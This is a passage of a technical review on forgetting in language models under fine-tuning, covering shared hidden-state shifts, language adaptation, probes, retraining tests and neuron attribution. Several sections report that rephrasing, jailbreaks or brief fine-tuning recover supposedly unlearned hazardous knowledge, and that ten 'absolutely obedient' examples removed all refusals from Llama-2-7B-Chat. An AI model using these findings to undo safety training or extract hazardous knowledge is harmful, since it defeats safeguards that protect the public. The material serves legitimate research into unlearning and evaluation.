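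Preventing a temporary collapse doesn't by itself protect old knowledge in the long run. Palit and colleagues blocked all weight changes along the shared direction throughout training, which prevented the collapse entirely. But after 5,000 steps the network recalled only 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the block.

### Tests in trained transformers

In the transformer trained on biographies, the average hidden state of set A moved as the simple network predicts. It moved away quickly, was furthest away around the low point, and then came partly back, while the fact-specific changes kept growing. Palit and colleagues then averaged the change in the logits over all facts about the same attribute and subtracted this average from each fact's logits. This removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. The result is stronger evidence than the matching curves because it shows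 how removing the shared change affects the answers.

Restoring the value and output matrices of the attention layers to their earlier weights removed 84% of the shift, while restoring the query and key matrices removed 11%. So the model mostly attended to the same words as before but passed on altered information about them. This transformer had no feed-forward layers. In another transformer that had them, recall of set A fell only to 53%, and the feed-forward and attention layers contributed about equally to the shift.

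A model trained on real text might not meet the conditions the researchers had built into their own model, so they repeated the test with OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They used 422 facts as the old knowledge, of which the model recalled 87% before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned it separately on two kinds of new facts, one about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, and the other about real products and their manufacturers. Neither kind shared answers with the old facts.

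In the first 25 to 30 steps, recall of the old facts rose to about 93%. The model had missed some of them only because it gave a higher probability to a continuation that wasn't an answer, and training on documents full of facts made answers more likely. A developer who tested only at this point would conclude that the fine-tuning was harmless. By step 80, recall of the old facts had dropped to 28% in the run trained on the invented people.

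The shift should come from the direction that all the new facts have in common, so removing that direction should bring the old facts back. For each of 112 weight matrices, the researchers calculated the difference between the fine-tuned and the original weights. Singular value decomposition splits this difference into a sum of simple matrices, each of which maps a single input direction to a single output direction. The researchers removed the largest of these matrices, which typically accounted for about 15% of the difference's squared size. As a control, they removed a random matrix of the same form and size instead.

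| New facts | Step | Old facts, fine-tuned model | Old facts, largest direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, fine-tuned model | New facts, largest direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

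Removing the largest direction brought back most of the lost facts, while the random control changed nothing. The model also lost many of its new facts, so the edit might just have undone part of the fine-tuning. To check, the researchers compared edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of new facts. With the real products, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%. No earlier point in the training run matched the edited model on both old and new facts.

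The control is weaker than it looks because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions hardly affects any particular hidden state. The result therefore shows that the size of the removed part doesn't matter, but not that only the largest direction matters. Removing the second-largest direction would be a stricter comparison.

With the real products, the model's recall of the old facts never recovered on its own and kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the information in the questions. The name of a car model indicates that the manufacturer is a carmaker, so the shared direction keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, and training never reverses the shift. An invented person's name provides no information about their employer. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of facts also differ in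 other ways, and they tested only one pretrained model.

Even in the favourable case, with the invented people, recall had recovered to only 38% by step 400, far below the original 87%. A developer who sees a collapse early in training can't count on more training to repair it, especially since real training data seldom consist of arbitrary facts.

### From facts to grammar and fluency

All these experiments concern facts, where a question has a single right answer. Grammar works differently. In pythia-1b, for example, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the same small set of neurons and attention heads whatever the subject, so there is no separate entry for each sentence that further training could displace.

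The account does predict, though, that a common shift, such as one towards legal vocabulary, would affect "is" and "are" about equally. The difference between their logits would then change little, although normalisation might shrink it. The model could therefore write worse English and still pass minimal-pair tests of agreement. Damage to a rule of grammar should be greater if the new data favour one form over the other, as a corpus written almost entirely in the past tense would.

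Palit and colleagues report that fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B raised its loss on a sample of ordinary text, and that removing the largest direction from each weight update kept this loss close to its original value. The change along that direction therefore seems to harm the prediction of ordinary words as well as the recall of facts. We can't tell from the average loss whether grammar, vocabulary or knowledge suffered.

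The mechanism seems more likely to apply when a model loses a whole language, because the right answers in single-language training are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary and texts in different languages share much of their structure. Training is also less likely to reverse the shift, since favouring Basque words remains useful throughout training on Basque. By this reasoning, language adaptation resembles the case of the real products, but nobody has yet traced the common shift in a model that is losing a language.

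### What a model loses when it learns a new language

Developers often adapt a model to a new language by continuing its pretraining on text in that language. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) applies this method to Llama 2, using 4.7 billion tokens of Basque. In one version, 20% of the training tokens were English, and in the other, none were.

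Training the 7-billion-weight model on Basque alone made it much better at predicting Basque text but barely better at answering questions in Basque. Its perplexity on Basque text fell from 23.64 to 3.58, close to the 3.35 reached by the version also trained on English. But its accuracy on multiple-choice tests in Basque rose only from 27.4% to 28.9%, while the other version reached 34.1%.

To find out what was missing, the researchers wrote a test called Copain, which needs almost no language. Each prompt contains a few examples, such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", from which the model must infer that it should give the largest number in the next list. Other items ask for the smallest or middle number, the only even or odd one, or the letter that comes first or last alphabetically. The table gives accuracy on this test before and after adaptation.

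| Model and new language | Before | After, with English | After, without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 44.7% | 43.4% | 20.1% |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 49.2% | 47.8% | 29.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 51.9% | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 41.3% | 42.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 44.7% | 32.6% | 23.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 44.7% | 30.8% | 27.3% |

Picking an element of each list at random would score about 31%. The Llama 2 models trained without English scored below that, so they must often have produced something that wasn't in the list. Besides losing the ability to find the rule, they no longer reliably followed the pattern of the examples, a skill that most multiple-choice tests require.

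When the 7-billion-weight model was trained without English, its accuracy on Copain fell nearly to zero within the first few steps, then recovered slowly and only in part. Its weights changed more in the first 10 steps than those of the version trained with English did in the whole run. The two versions' scores on the Basque tests didn't differ noticeably until about step 3,000. Including English in only the first tenth of training preserved nearly as much ability (42.9% on Copain) as including it throughout, which supports the view that the critical period is at the start. A developer who adapts a model to a new language should therefore test its older abilities within the first hundred steps, and shouldn't rely on perplexity in the new language.

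The early collapse and slow recovery resemble the results with invented people, but similar curves don't prove a common cause. Elhady and colleagues measured how far the weights had moved but didn't measure whether the hidden states had moved together.

The layers responsible for one lost ability can differ from those responsible for another, even after the same training run. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, adapted a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights to five language families and then moved individual groups of layers back towards their original weights. Reverting the middle layers restored the most reading comprehension. For translation, the best layers to revert varied with the language family and the direction of translation.

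### Answering in the wrong language

A fine-tuned model can also retain a language but fail to use it when asked. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 117,000 sentence pairs, each pairing English with Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese. They tested the model on translation between the non-English languages, such as German into Czech. The share of translations in the right language fell from 85.1% before fine-tuning to 22.1% afterwards.

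German sentences in the training data always had English translations, so the model had learned to translate German input into English, even when the task was to translate it into Czech. The model could still write Czech. When it translated in the directions it had trained on, including English into Czech, 96.7% of its output was in the right language.

Another copy, trained on the same sentence pairs but with instructions written in the target language, used the right language in 82.0% of translations between non-English languages, so the sentence pairs alone did not cause the fault. With English instructions, the model seems to have learned to ignore the name of the target language, because the input language already determined which language to use. An instruction written in Czech is harder to ignore than the word "Czech" in an English one. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights was barely affected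 by the same data, so developers have to test each model for this fault.

The loss of older language abilities is more severe in models whose output language is set by a special token. In M2M-124, a family of translation models, each language has its own token, and fine-tuning uses only the tokens for languages in the new data. After training on 54 million sentence pairs in Javanese, Malay, Tagalog and English, these models' scores for some translations into other languages approached zero. To test whether the token was responsible, Liu and Niehues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the same data twice, once with language tokens and once with ordinary instructions. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, the version with tokens scored 60.9 for translations into languages missing from the training pairs. The version with instructions scored 65.3, slightly better than the 64.0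 before fine-tuning.

### What makes the loss worse

How much a model loses depends on the amount of new data relative to the model's size. In Liu and Niehues's experiments, larger models lost less than smaller ones from the same family, and more data caused greater losses in every model. The large and small datasets also differed in languages and quality, so the researchers took samples of different sizes from the large one to isolate the effect of quantity. With 12,000 sentence pairs for each pair of languages, little changed. With 120,000, losses began to appear, especially in translations into languages missing from the training data, and with 1.2 million they were severe. The largest model in the study had 8 billion weights, so the results may not extend to the much larger models companies now deploy.

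Higher learning rates also do more harm, at least at first. In the biography experiments, the collapse was deeper at higher learning rates, and in the transformer with feed-forward layers, halving the rate left only a shallow collapse. Palit and colleagues point out that their equations don't explain this, because the equations describe training in infinitely small steps. The timing of the collapse followed the learning of the new facts. The low point ranged from step 34 to step 100 depending on the learning rate and the number of examples per step, but each time the model had learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then.

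Developers often use LoRA as a precaution. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small addition to each matrix. The addition is the product of two narrow matrices, so it can make changes along only a few directions. The evidence for LoRA is mixed. Liu and Niehues found that Qwen2.5 lost about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. When Elhady and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Basque alone with LoRA, it kept its ability to follow patterns but barely improved on the Basque tests.

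These results are compatible with the common-shift account. LoRA limits the number of directions in which the weights can change, but that can't prevent a shift that needs only one direction. LoRA helps if it keeps the total change small, but then the model may also learn little.

Studies disagree on whether the training method matters. *Retaining by Doing* found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, and the common shift suggests a possible reason. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it already gives with some probability, so they are less likely to lie in a region it would otherwise avoid. Palit and colleagues tested only supervised training, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

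A model tends to lose more when the new language is unfamiliar and when the old language was never strong. Llama 2 had seen almost no Basque (less than 0.005% of its training data, according to its developers), and its older abilities declined badly. Llama 3.1 already predicted Basque well before adaptation and lost almost nothing, even without English in the adaptation data. In *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?*, Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025) tested 52 languages and found that those in non-Latin scripts are the most vulnerable. The script may not be the cause, since many of these languages also have less training data. Compression also harms these languages most, so developers who adapt a model and then compress it need to test it in these languages after each step.

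## Testing whether an ability is erased or only inaccessible

Suppose a model stops answering correctly in Czech after further training. It may have lost its Czech, or its Czech may still be stored while something else keeps it out of the answers. The test score can't distinguish the two, because accuracy depends only on which token has the highest logit. If the right answer has a logit of 10 and the best wrong answer has 8, the model answers correctly. If training then raises the wrong answer's logit to 11, the model answers incorrectly, even though the right answer's logit is still 10.

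Psychologists have long distinguished between stored and accessible memories, and Palit and colleagues cite Tulving and Pearlstone's 1966 work on the distinction. It affects repair because a developer has to teach an erased ability from scratch, possibly with a great deal of data, but may be able to restore an inaccessible one with a few examples.

It makes sense to start by changing the prompt, which takes the least work and leaves the model unchanged. A probe requires access to the hidden states and a small amount of training outside the model. Retraining changes the weights, so developers should only do it on a copy.

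### Changing the prompt

Palit and colleagues credit Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) with finding that a different prompt can restore abilities a language model seems to have lost. Similarly, the fine-tuned Llama 3 that failed to translate German into Czech still wrote Czech when the input was English.

More evidence comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget particular material, such as instructions for making weapons. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods and found that simply rephrasing the questions, or including five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold.

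One of their test sets, WMDP, covers hazardous knowledge and has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. A tenfold rise on it would have to start at 10% or lower, which means the model must often have given no valid answer or avoided the right one. A rise from there to 25% could simply mean that the model had begun to pick options again, so only accuracy clearly above 25% is evidence of stored knowledge.

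A model can also learn a task from worked examples. An undamaged Llama 2 could often infer from a few lists of numbers that it should give the largest number, so success after such examples doesn't prove that the model already knew the rule. It can't learn the Basque word for "knife" from five examples, though, unless they contain the word. The developer should therefore keep the tested answers out of the examples and give the same prompt to a model that never had the ability.

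An ability may still be there even if no prompt brings it out. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) put Yi-6B and Qwen2.5-7B through repeated rounds of unlearning. In some runs, performance collapsed even on material the models should have kept. Adversarial prompts and five examples from the forgotten material didn't restore it, but brief fine-tuning did. A prompt can only use what the damaged weights still make available, so a failed prompt test is a reason to try a more invasive one, such as fine-tuning.

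### Probing the hidden states

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. For the fragment "The keys to the cabinet", a probe for the number of the subject would take the hidden state *h* at "cabinet" and calculate

score = w · h + b

A positive score means plural and a negative one singular. The researcher fits the vector *w* and the number *b* to sentences with known answers, then tests the probe on new sentences. If the damaged model writes "is" but the probe still detects the plural, the information has reached the right position but the model is not using it.

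In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) studied image classifiers that learned ten groups of images one after another. The networks' own output layers often misclassified images from earlier groups, but new probes on the last hidden states could still tell them apart. The researchers call the drop in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and the drop in probe accuracy deep forgetting. For instance, if the network's accuracy on an old group falls from 80% to 20% and a probe's falls from 82% to 75%, shallow forgetting is 60 points and deep forgetting is 7.

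The gap between the two was large when all groups shared one output layer and much smaller when each group had its own. Networks pretrained on a large image collection showed hardly any deep forgetting. Language models are also pretrained and use a single output layer for everything, so they might show a similar gap, but the experiments did not include any.

Their theory also suggests that inaccessible information can fade. If training no longer includes the old images, the information that still distinguishes them lies in directions that the new task doesn't use. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, then multiplies the average hidden state of an old class by 1 − ηλ per step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the settings for one of their networks, this average would halve in about 69,000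 steps. The result applies only late in training, once the loss on the new data is near zero, but it is still a reason to save the first checkpoint that shows a loss of ability and run the tests on it.

The usual objection to probes is that they can learn the task themselves. With 2,048 entries in each hidden state, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels on 2,000 sentences, including random ones, so its accuracy on its own training sentences means nothing. Several controls help:

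- **New words.** The test sentences should contain nouns that the probe never saw in training. Otherwise it could memorise that "keys" is plural.
- **A layer without the answer.** The first hidden state at "cabinet" depends only on that word, so a probe there should be right half the time. If it does better, the test sentences give the answer away, perhaps because "cabinet" follows plural subjects more often than singular ones.
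- **An untrained network.** Random attention weights still mix some information from earlier words into later positions. A probe on a network with random weights measures how much of the score comes from this mixing and from the probe's own learning.
- **The known good version.** A new probe for each version shows how much information the damage removed. If a new probe works on the damaged model but the good version's probe doesn't, the information is still there in a different form. This would happen if training had rotated the hidden states.

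A probe can also miss knowledge the model still has. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes score poorly on models treated with an unlearning method called RMU, although jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's restrictions) can still extract the information. A probe reads only the hidden states the model computes for a particular prompt, and these may not contain stored knowledge that the prompt doesn't activate.

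### Retraining on one half and testing on the other

Retraining can reveal knowledge that neither a prompt nor a probe finds, but it can also teach the ability afresh. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, designed an experiment that avoids this problem. They created 200,000 invented people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and the employer's city. The experiment had four steps:

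1. They trained a language model from random weights on short biographies of 100,000 of these people. The biographies were the model's only source for the facts.
2. They fine-tuned it on questions about people from this group, such as "What is the birth city of Curtis Chase Emley?" This is Task 0. It taught the model to answer questions but contained no new facts.
3. They fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered. This is Task 1.
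4. At checkpoints along the way, they fine-tuned the model on half of the Task 0 data for one pass and tested it on the other half.

Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1 and later rose slightly, to about 20%. Recovered accuracy, measured after the brief retraining in step 4, stayed near 100% during those 150 steps and was still 96% at the end of Task 1. The model had therefore kept nearly all the facts, even though it answered most questions about them incorrectly.

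This conclusion depends on the held-out half, because retraining on the test questions would let the model relearn the answers, and a score of 96% would be no evidence of what it had kept. Retraining on other people's birth cities can restore the model's ability to answer such questions, but it provides no information about where Curtis Chase Emley was born. The researchers drew nearly all the attributes independently and at random, from pools of 200 birth cities, 300 universities and 100 fields of study, so guesses would be right 1% of the time or less. The exception is the employer's city, which is determined by the employer. A model that has learned which company is in which city can work out the city for a held-out person, but only if it has retained that person's employer.

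The accuracy curve without retraining shows the average probability of the correct first token, while the recovered-accuracy curve counts only fully correct answers. A large gap remains when both are measured by whole-answer accuracy, which was 11.2% without retraining at the end of Task 1. Retraining recovered about 85 of the roughly 89 points lost. The paper's main text and appendix disagree on whether Task 0 covered all 100,000 people or only 50,000, but the reasoning about the held-out half is the same either way.

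Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost task alignment, their term for the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. They formally define forgetting as spurious if performance on the old task drops but training on data that shares no facts with that task restores it. The shared shift that Palit and colleagues found in hidden states is one possible mechanism.

A smaller experiment tested refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which at first refused every harmful request in a standard test. After ten passes over ten examples that taught it to be an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. The researchers then collected ten harmful requests, had the original model write refusals to them, and fine-tuned the compliant model on the requests and refusals for ten passes. Its refusal rate rose to about 99%.

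This fast recovery suggests that some effect of the earlier safety training remained, but the evidence is weaker than in the biography experiment. Refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples might be enough to teach it to a model that never had safety training. A model that refused every request would also score 100%. To rule out both explanations, a developer would have to give the same ten examples to a base model and check that the restored model still answers harmless questions.

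In continual instruction tuning, where a model learns a series of tasks, Zheng and colleagues also saw Llama 3's accuracy on some tasks fall to zero and then recover during later training. A developer who tested only at the low point could mistake the drop for a permanent loss. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, proposes fixed thresholds to identify spurious forgetting automatically. However, one threshold treats any large change in hidden states as true forgetting, even though facts can remain recoverable when all hidden states shift in the same way.

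### Retraining models after unlearning

Unlearning is a demanding test because developers are trying to remove the knowledge. Under Deeb and Roger's strict definition of removal, a model has completely lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 only if its weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from chance differences in training, had the founding year been 1949.

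Nobody can directly check whether a fact has been erased, so the researchers tested whether brief retraining brought facts back. They divided each set of facts into five parts of 157 questions, with as little shared information between parts as possible. They applied unlearning to all five parts, retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining included the years of twentieth-century events, school and professional subjects, and hazardous knowledge from WMDP. The researchers tried three unlearning methods and focused on runs that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

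Their measure, the recovery rate, is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods. A model that only guessed would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of about 31% if the original model scored 80%. The measured rates were far above that, so most of the facts had still been in the weights.

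The researchers also fine-tuned the model on made-up random birthdays before unlearning them. Two of the unlearning methods then had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, and part of its accuracy above chance may come from picking the best of several learning rates and training lengths. If the original model scored close to 100% on the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is about what true erasure would produce. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. Abilities that a model acquired late may be easier to erase than those from pretraining, but the researchers tested only one set of fine-tuned facts.

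A test that finds no remaining knowledge is informative only if it can detect such knowledge when it exists. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model with hidden facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on random birthdays until it got 98% right. They froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. Accuracy dropped to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

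Even so, a failed recovery doesn't prove erasure. If a model suppressed each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. Recovery may also fail because the learning rate is wrong. When the researchers tested a model whose developers had tried to make it resistant to fine-tuning, they recovered the knowledge only after an extensive search through training settings.

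Some of the retraining results from Xu and colleagues are weaker evidence that a model still stores the information. One unlearning method lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the chosen texts from 78.9% to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. A single round of fine-tuning on the same texts raised it to about 77%, but this round could have retaught them. The tests that used other material for retraining are more convincing, because the model still improved, though more slowly. Doshi and Stickland report that training on unrelated data restored performance almost completely.

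After some longer series of unlearning requests, retraining didn't restore the lost performance, which Xu and colleagues call irreversible forgetting. However, they limited the retraining data to the size of the forgotten set, so retraining on more data might still have worked.

### When the ability is a rule

Grammar is rarely as easy to split into independent halves as facts are. If a developer retrains a model on "the keys are" and "the dogs are", it may learn the agreement rule and then get "the books are" right, whether or not it had kept any of its earlier ability. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this limit for skills such as programming.

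Some parts of a language are arbitrary enough for the method. In German, the word for "spoon" is masculine, "fork" is feminine and "knife" is neuter, and nothing about the objects explains why. A developer could retrain a damaged model on sentences with 500 such nouns and test whether it picks the right article for 500 others. The test nouns must not appear in the retraining text, and their endings should give no clue to their gender. If the three genders are equally common, a model that doesn't know the nouns' genders should be right about a third of the time.

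For a rule such as agreement, the developer can measure how quickly the model relearns it. Hermann Ebbinghaus used this idea in his memory experiments of 1885, and the standard measure is called savings:

savings = (steps to learn − steps to relearn) / steps to learn

If a model took 1,000 steps to learn grammatical agreement and takes 200 to relearn it, relearning takes 80% fewer steps, a reduction called savings. Connectionist networks show savings too. Palit and colleagues also cite studies in which training such networks on some associations restored unrelated ones they had forgotten, including Harvey and Stone's *Unicycling Helps Your French* (1996).

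Deeb and Roger consider the lack of a reliable baseline the main weakness of relearning speed as a test. The number of steps in the original pretraining is a poor baseline because the model was learning everything else at the same time. Ideally, the developer would compare against a second model of the same design that had never encountered the rule, but few can afford to pretrain one for a test. An early checkpoint is cheaper, but it will learn nearly everything more slowly because it knows less overall.

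A practical alternative is to compare how quickly the damaged model relearns a lost rule with how quickly it learns an invented one of similar difficulty, such as a verb ending that depends on the subject. If it relearns subject-verb agreement in 50 training steps but needs 2,000 for the invented rule, it probably retained something useful for agreement. Fast relearning doesn't show that the original ability is intact, though. A model that has lost Spanish may relearn it quickly because it still knows Portuguese.

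### Recoverable is not the same as usable

An ability that comes back only after fine-tuning doesn't help people using the current model. In the biography experiment, the model answered 11.2% of the old questions correctly at the end of Task 1 and reached 96% only after retraining. Worked examples in the prompt can make an ability usable without retraining, but someone has to add them to every request. Developers should therefore report how well the model performs under normal conditions, as well as how much of the loss can be recovered and by what means.

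| Test result | What a developer can conclude |
|---|---|
| A reworded prompt restores the ability | The ability is stored, and the model can use it with the right prompt. |
| Worked examples restore it, but don't help a model that never had it | The ability is probably stored. Without that comparison, the examples may have taught it. |
| No prompt restores it | The question remains open, because retraining may still succeed. |
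| A probe succeeds on new words, and its controls stay near chance | The hidden states contain the information. The model may not use it. |
| A probe fails on the damaged model but works on the good version | The information isn't available to a linear probe at that layer for these prompts. It may still be in the weights. |
| Retraining on some facts restores independent ones, and a model that never knew them stays near chance | The facts were still stored in the weights. |
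| Retraining on the lost material restores it, with no comparison model | The model can learn the material. It may or may not have kept it. |
| The model relearns a rule much faster than a suitable baseline | Something useful survived, either the rule or related knowledge. |
| Retraining with several learning rates gives no advantage over a model that never had the ability | Erasure is the likeliest explanation, but the test can't prove it. |

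## Locating the components that language depends on

A developer who wants to repair a damaged language ability needs to know which parts of the model produce it, whether the model has lost the ability or only lost access to it. The search has to start with a version of the model known to have the ability, because the computation behind it may no longer exist in the damaged version. For example, a model that continues "The keys on the table" with "is" no longer performs the computation that makes the verb agree with "keys".

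### Attribution patching, step by step

The direct method would be to change one neuron at a time and watch what happens to the verb. A model with 123 billion weights can have about 2.5 million neurons in its feed-forward layers, so this would take about 2.5 million runs for a single sentence. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron from two runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients during training. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used it as follows:

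1. Run the model on two inputs that differ only in what decides the answer, such as "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". Both must have the same number of tokens. Record the value of every neuron at the last token.
2. Subtract each neuron's value for "key" from its value for "keys". This is the activation difference.
3. Calculate how much the gap between the logits of "are" and "is" would change if the neuron's value rose slightly. This is the gradient.
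4. Multiply the two numbers, add up the products over many sentence pairs, and rank the neurons by the total.

For one neuron with value z and one pair of sentences, the score is

attribution = (z_keys − z_key) × ∂(logit_are − logit_is) / ∂z

Three invented neurons show what the ranking rewards.

| Neuron | Value for "keys" | Value for "key" | Difference | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
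| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to the plural and affects the verb. Replacing its value with the one it has for "key" should shrink the gap between "are" and "is" by about 1. Neuron B responds to the plural even more strongly, but the verb hardly depends on it. Neuron C affects the verb but has the same value in both sentences, so it can't carry the information that the subject is plural.

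The model may still need neuron C. Setting it to zero would change the gap by roughly 1.8, probably more than any change to neuron A would. Attribution patching finds the neurons that carry a distinction, but not everything a task requires. For example, it would give a low score to a critical neuron that keeps all text coherent in the same way whatever the subject.

The score is also only an estimate, because a gradient gives the slope at a single point. Suppose the gap stays at 5 while a neuron's value is above 1 and collapses below that. At a value of 3 the slope is zero, so the neuron scores zero, although replacing its value with 0.5 would change the verb. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs, but they still trust the ranking of the scores more than their sizes.

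The developer therefore has to check the ranking with a real lesion, by running "The keys on the table" again with the top-ranked neurons set to the values they had for "The key on the table". If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", these neurons do carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

The choice of which components and token positions to score also limits what a search can find. Han and colleagues scored only feed-forward neurons, and only at the last token. In pythia-1b, that search would miss both the ten neurons at the subject's position and the attention head that carries the plural to the verb. To find the whole path, a developer also has to score attention heads and earlier positions.

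### Language neurons in six large models

Han and colleagues applied the method to six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion weights, using 46 tasks in four groups. Eight tasks tested language, 20 tested formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine tested everyday physics (such as whether a rubber duck floats) and nine tested social reasoning (such as how someone feels after losing a competition). The researchers chose these groups because neuroscientists link each of them to a different network in the human brain, though many of the individual tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner.

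For each task, the researchers took the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in at least one of the sets. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same group and 3.0% for tasks from different groups. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, that is about 460 shared neurons within a group and about 120 across groups. Two random sets of this size from a model with two million neurons would share about two. Tasks from different groups therefore use mostly different neurons, but they share far more of them than they would by chance.

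Overlap alone doesn't show that the neurons matter, so the researchers tested each set on all the other tasks. For example, they could take the neurons found with subject-verb agreement and have the model continue "Some customers know these", where the right word is "men". As it did so, they gave those neurons the values from "Some customers know this", where the right word is "man". An item counted as correct only if the model got both versions right, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

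| Neurons found with | Drop on other tasks in the same group | Drop on tasks in other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language neurons were by far the most selective. Lesioning the other groups' neurons lowered language scores by only 0.4 points on average. Only the social reasoning result could be due to chance.

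The figure of 20.4 points overstates what a model would lose if these neurons stopped working, because the lesion gives them values from the opposite sentence, which push the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this method lowered scores on language tasks by 19.6 points. Setting the same neurons to zero lowered them by 8.5 points, and replacing their values with averages lowered them by 6.2. Tasks in the other groups lost no more than 0.7 points with any of the three methods, so the damage was largely confined to language tasks in each case.

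The researchers also tested how lesions affect written answers by asking Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they lesioned language neurons, the model still reasoned correctly that the heated band would pull back less strongly and return less fully to its original length, but it made grammatical errors and wrote non-words such as "entangment". When they lesioned physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

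This example comes from one question put to one model. To make the effect visible, the researchers had to set 5% of the neurons to zero, which is 50 times the share in the main experiment. Larger lesions are less selective. When the researchers replaced the values of 5% of this model's neurons in the main tests, tasks from the same group lost 43.0 points and tasks from other groups lost 16.6. The example shows that grammar can fail while reasoning largely survives, but not how often that happens.

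### Ability or vocabulary?

Tasks in one group use similar words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, for instance, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. The neurons might therefore respond to the topic and contribute little to the ability. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights that has learned the words but can't do most of the tasks. It got 77% of the language items right and between 3% and 9% of the items in the other three groups. The three low scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a question.

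GPT-2's neurons separated language from everything else but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. If shared vocabulary were enough to produce the groups, all four should have appeared. The comparison is weaker evidence about language, because GPT-2 can do the language tasks and did separate them. GPT-2 also differs from the six larger models in training, not just ability.

Measuring the similarity of the prompts themselves gives more direct evidence. The researchers sorted the tasks into four clusters by neuron overlap and compared these with the four intended groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best of four measures of text similarity scored 0.39. Vocabulary therefore explains only part of the grouping.

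However, the language group is narrower than its name suggests. Six of its eight tasks test agreement: one between subject and verb, three between determiner and noun, one between a pronoun and the gender of a name, and one between a number and an invented noun. The other two test the use of "any" after a negation and whether the model knows that sapphires are gems. No task tests word order in complex sentences or the ability to write a paragraph, so the neurons may matter more for agreement than for language as a whole.

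### Outlier neurons as an alternative explanation

Earlier studies claimed to find a language network inside models, but Hanna and colleagues argue that these networks may be artefacts. For example, *The LLM Language Network* by AlKhamissi and colleagues identified the neurons whose activations differed most between real sentences and lists of non-words, and showed that setting them to zero harmed the model's language. Hanna and colleagues object that some outlier neurons have values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. A search for large differences tends to pick these outliers, and even storing their values less precisely can ruin a model. The damage could therefore come from losing a few outliers, as with the massive activations described earlier, rather than from losing anything specific to language.

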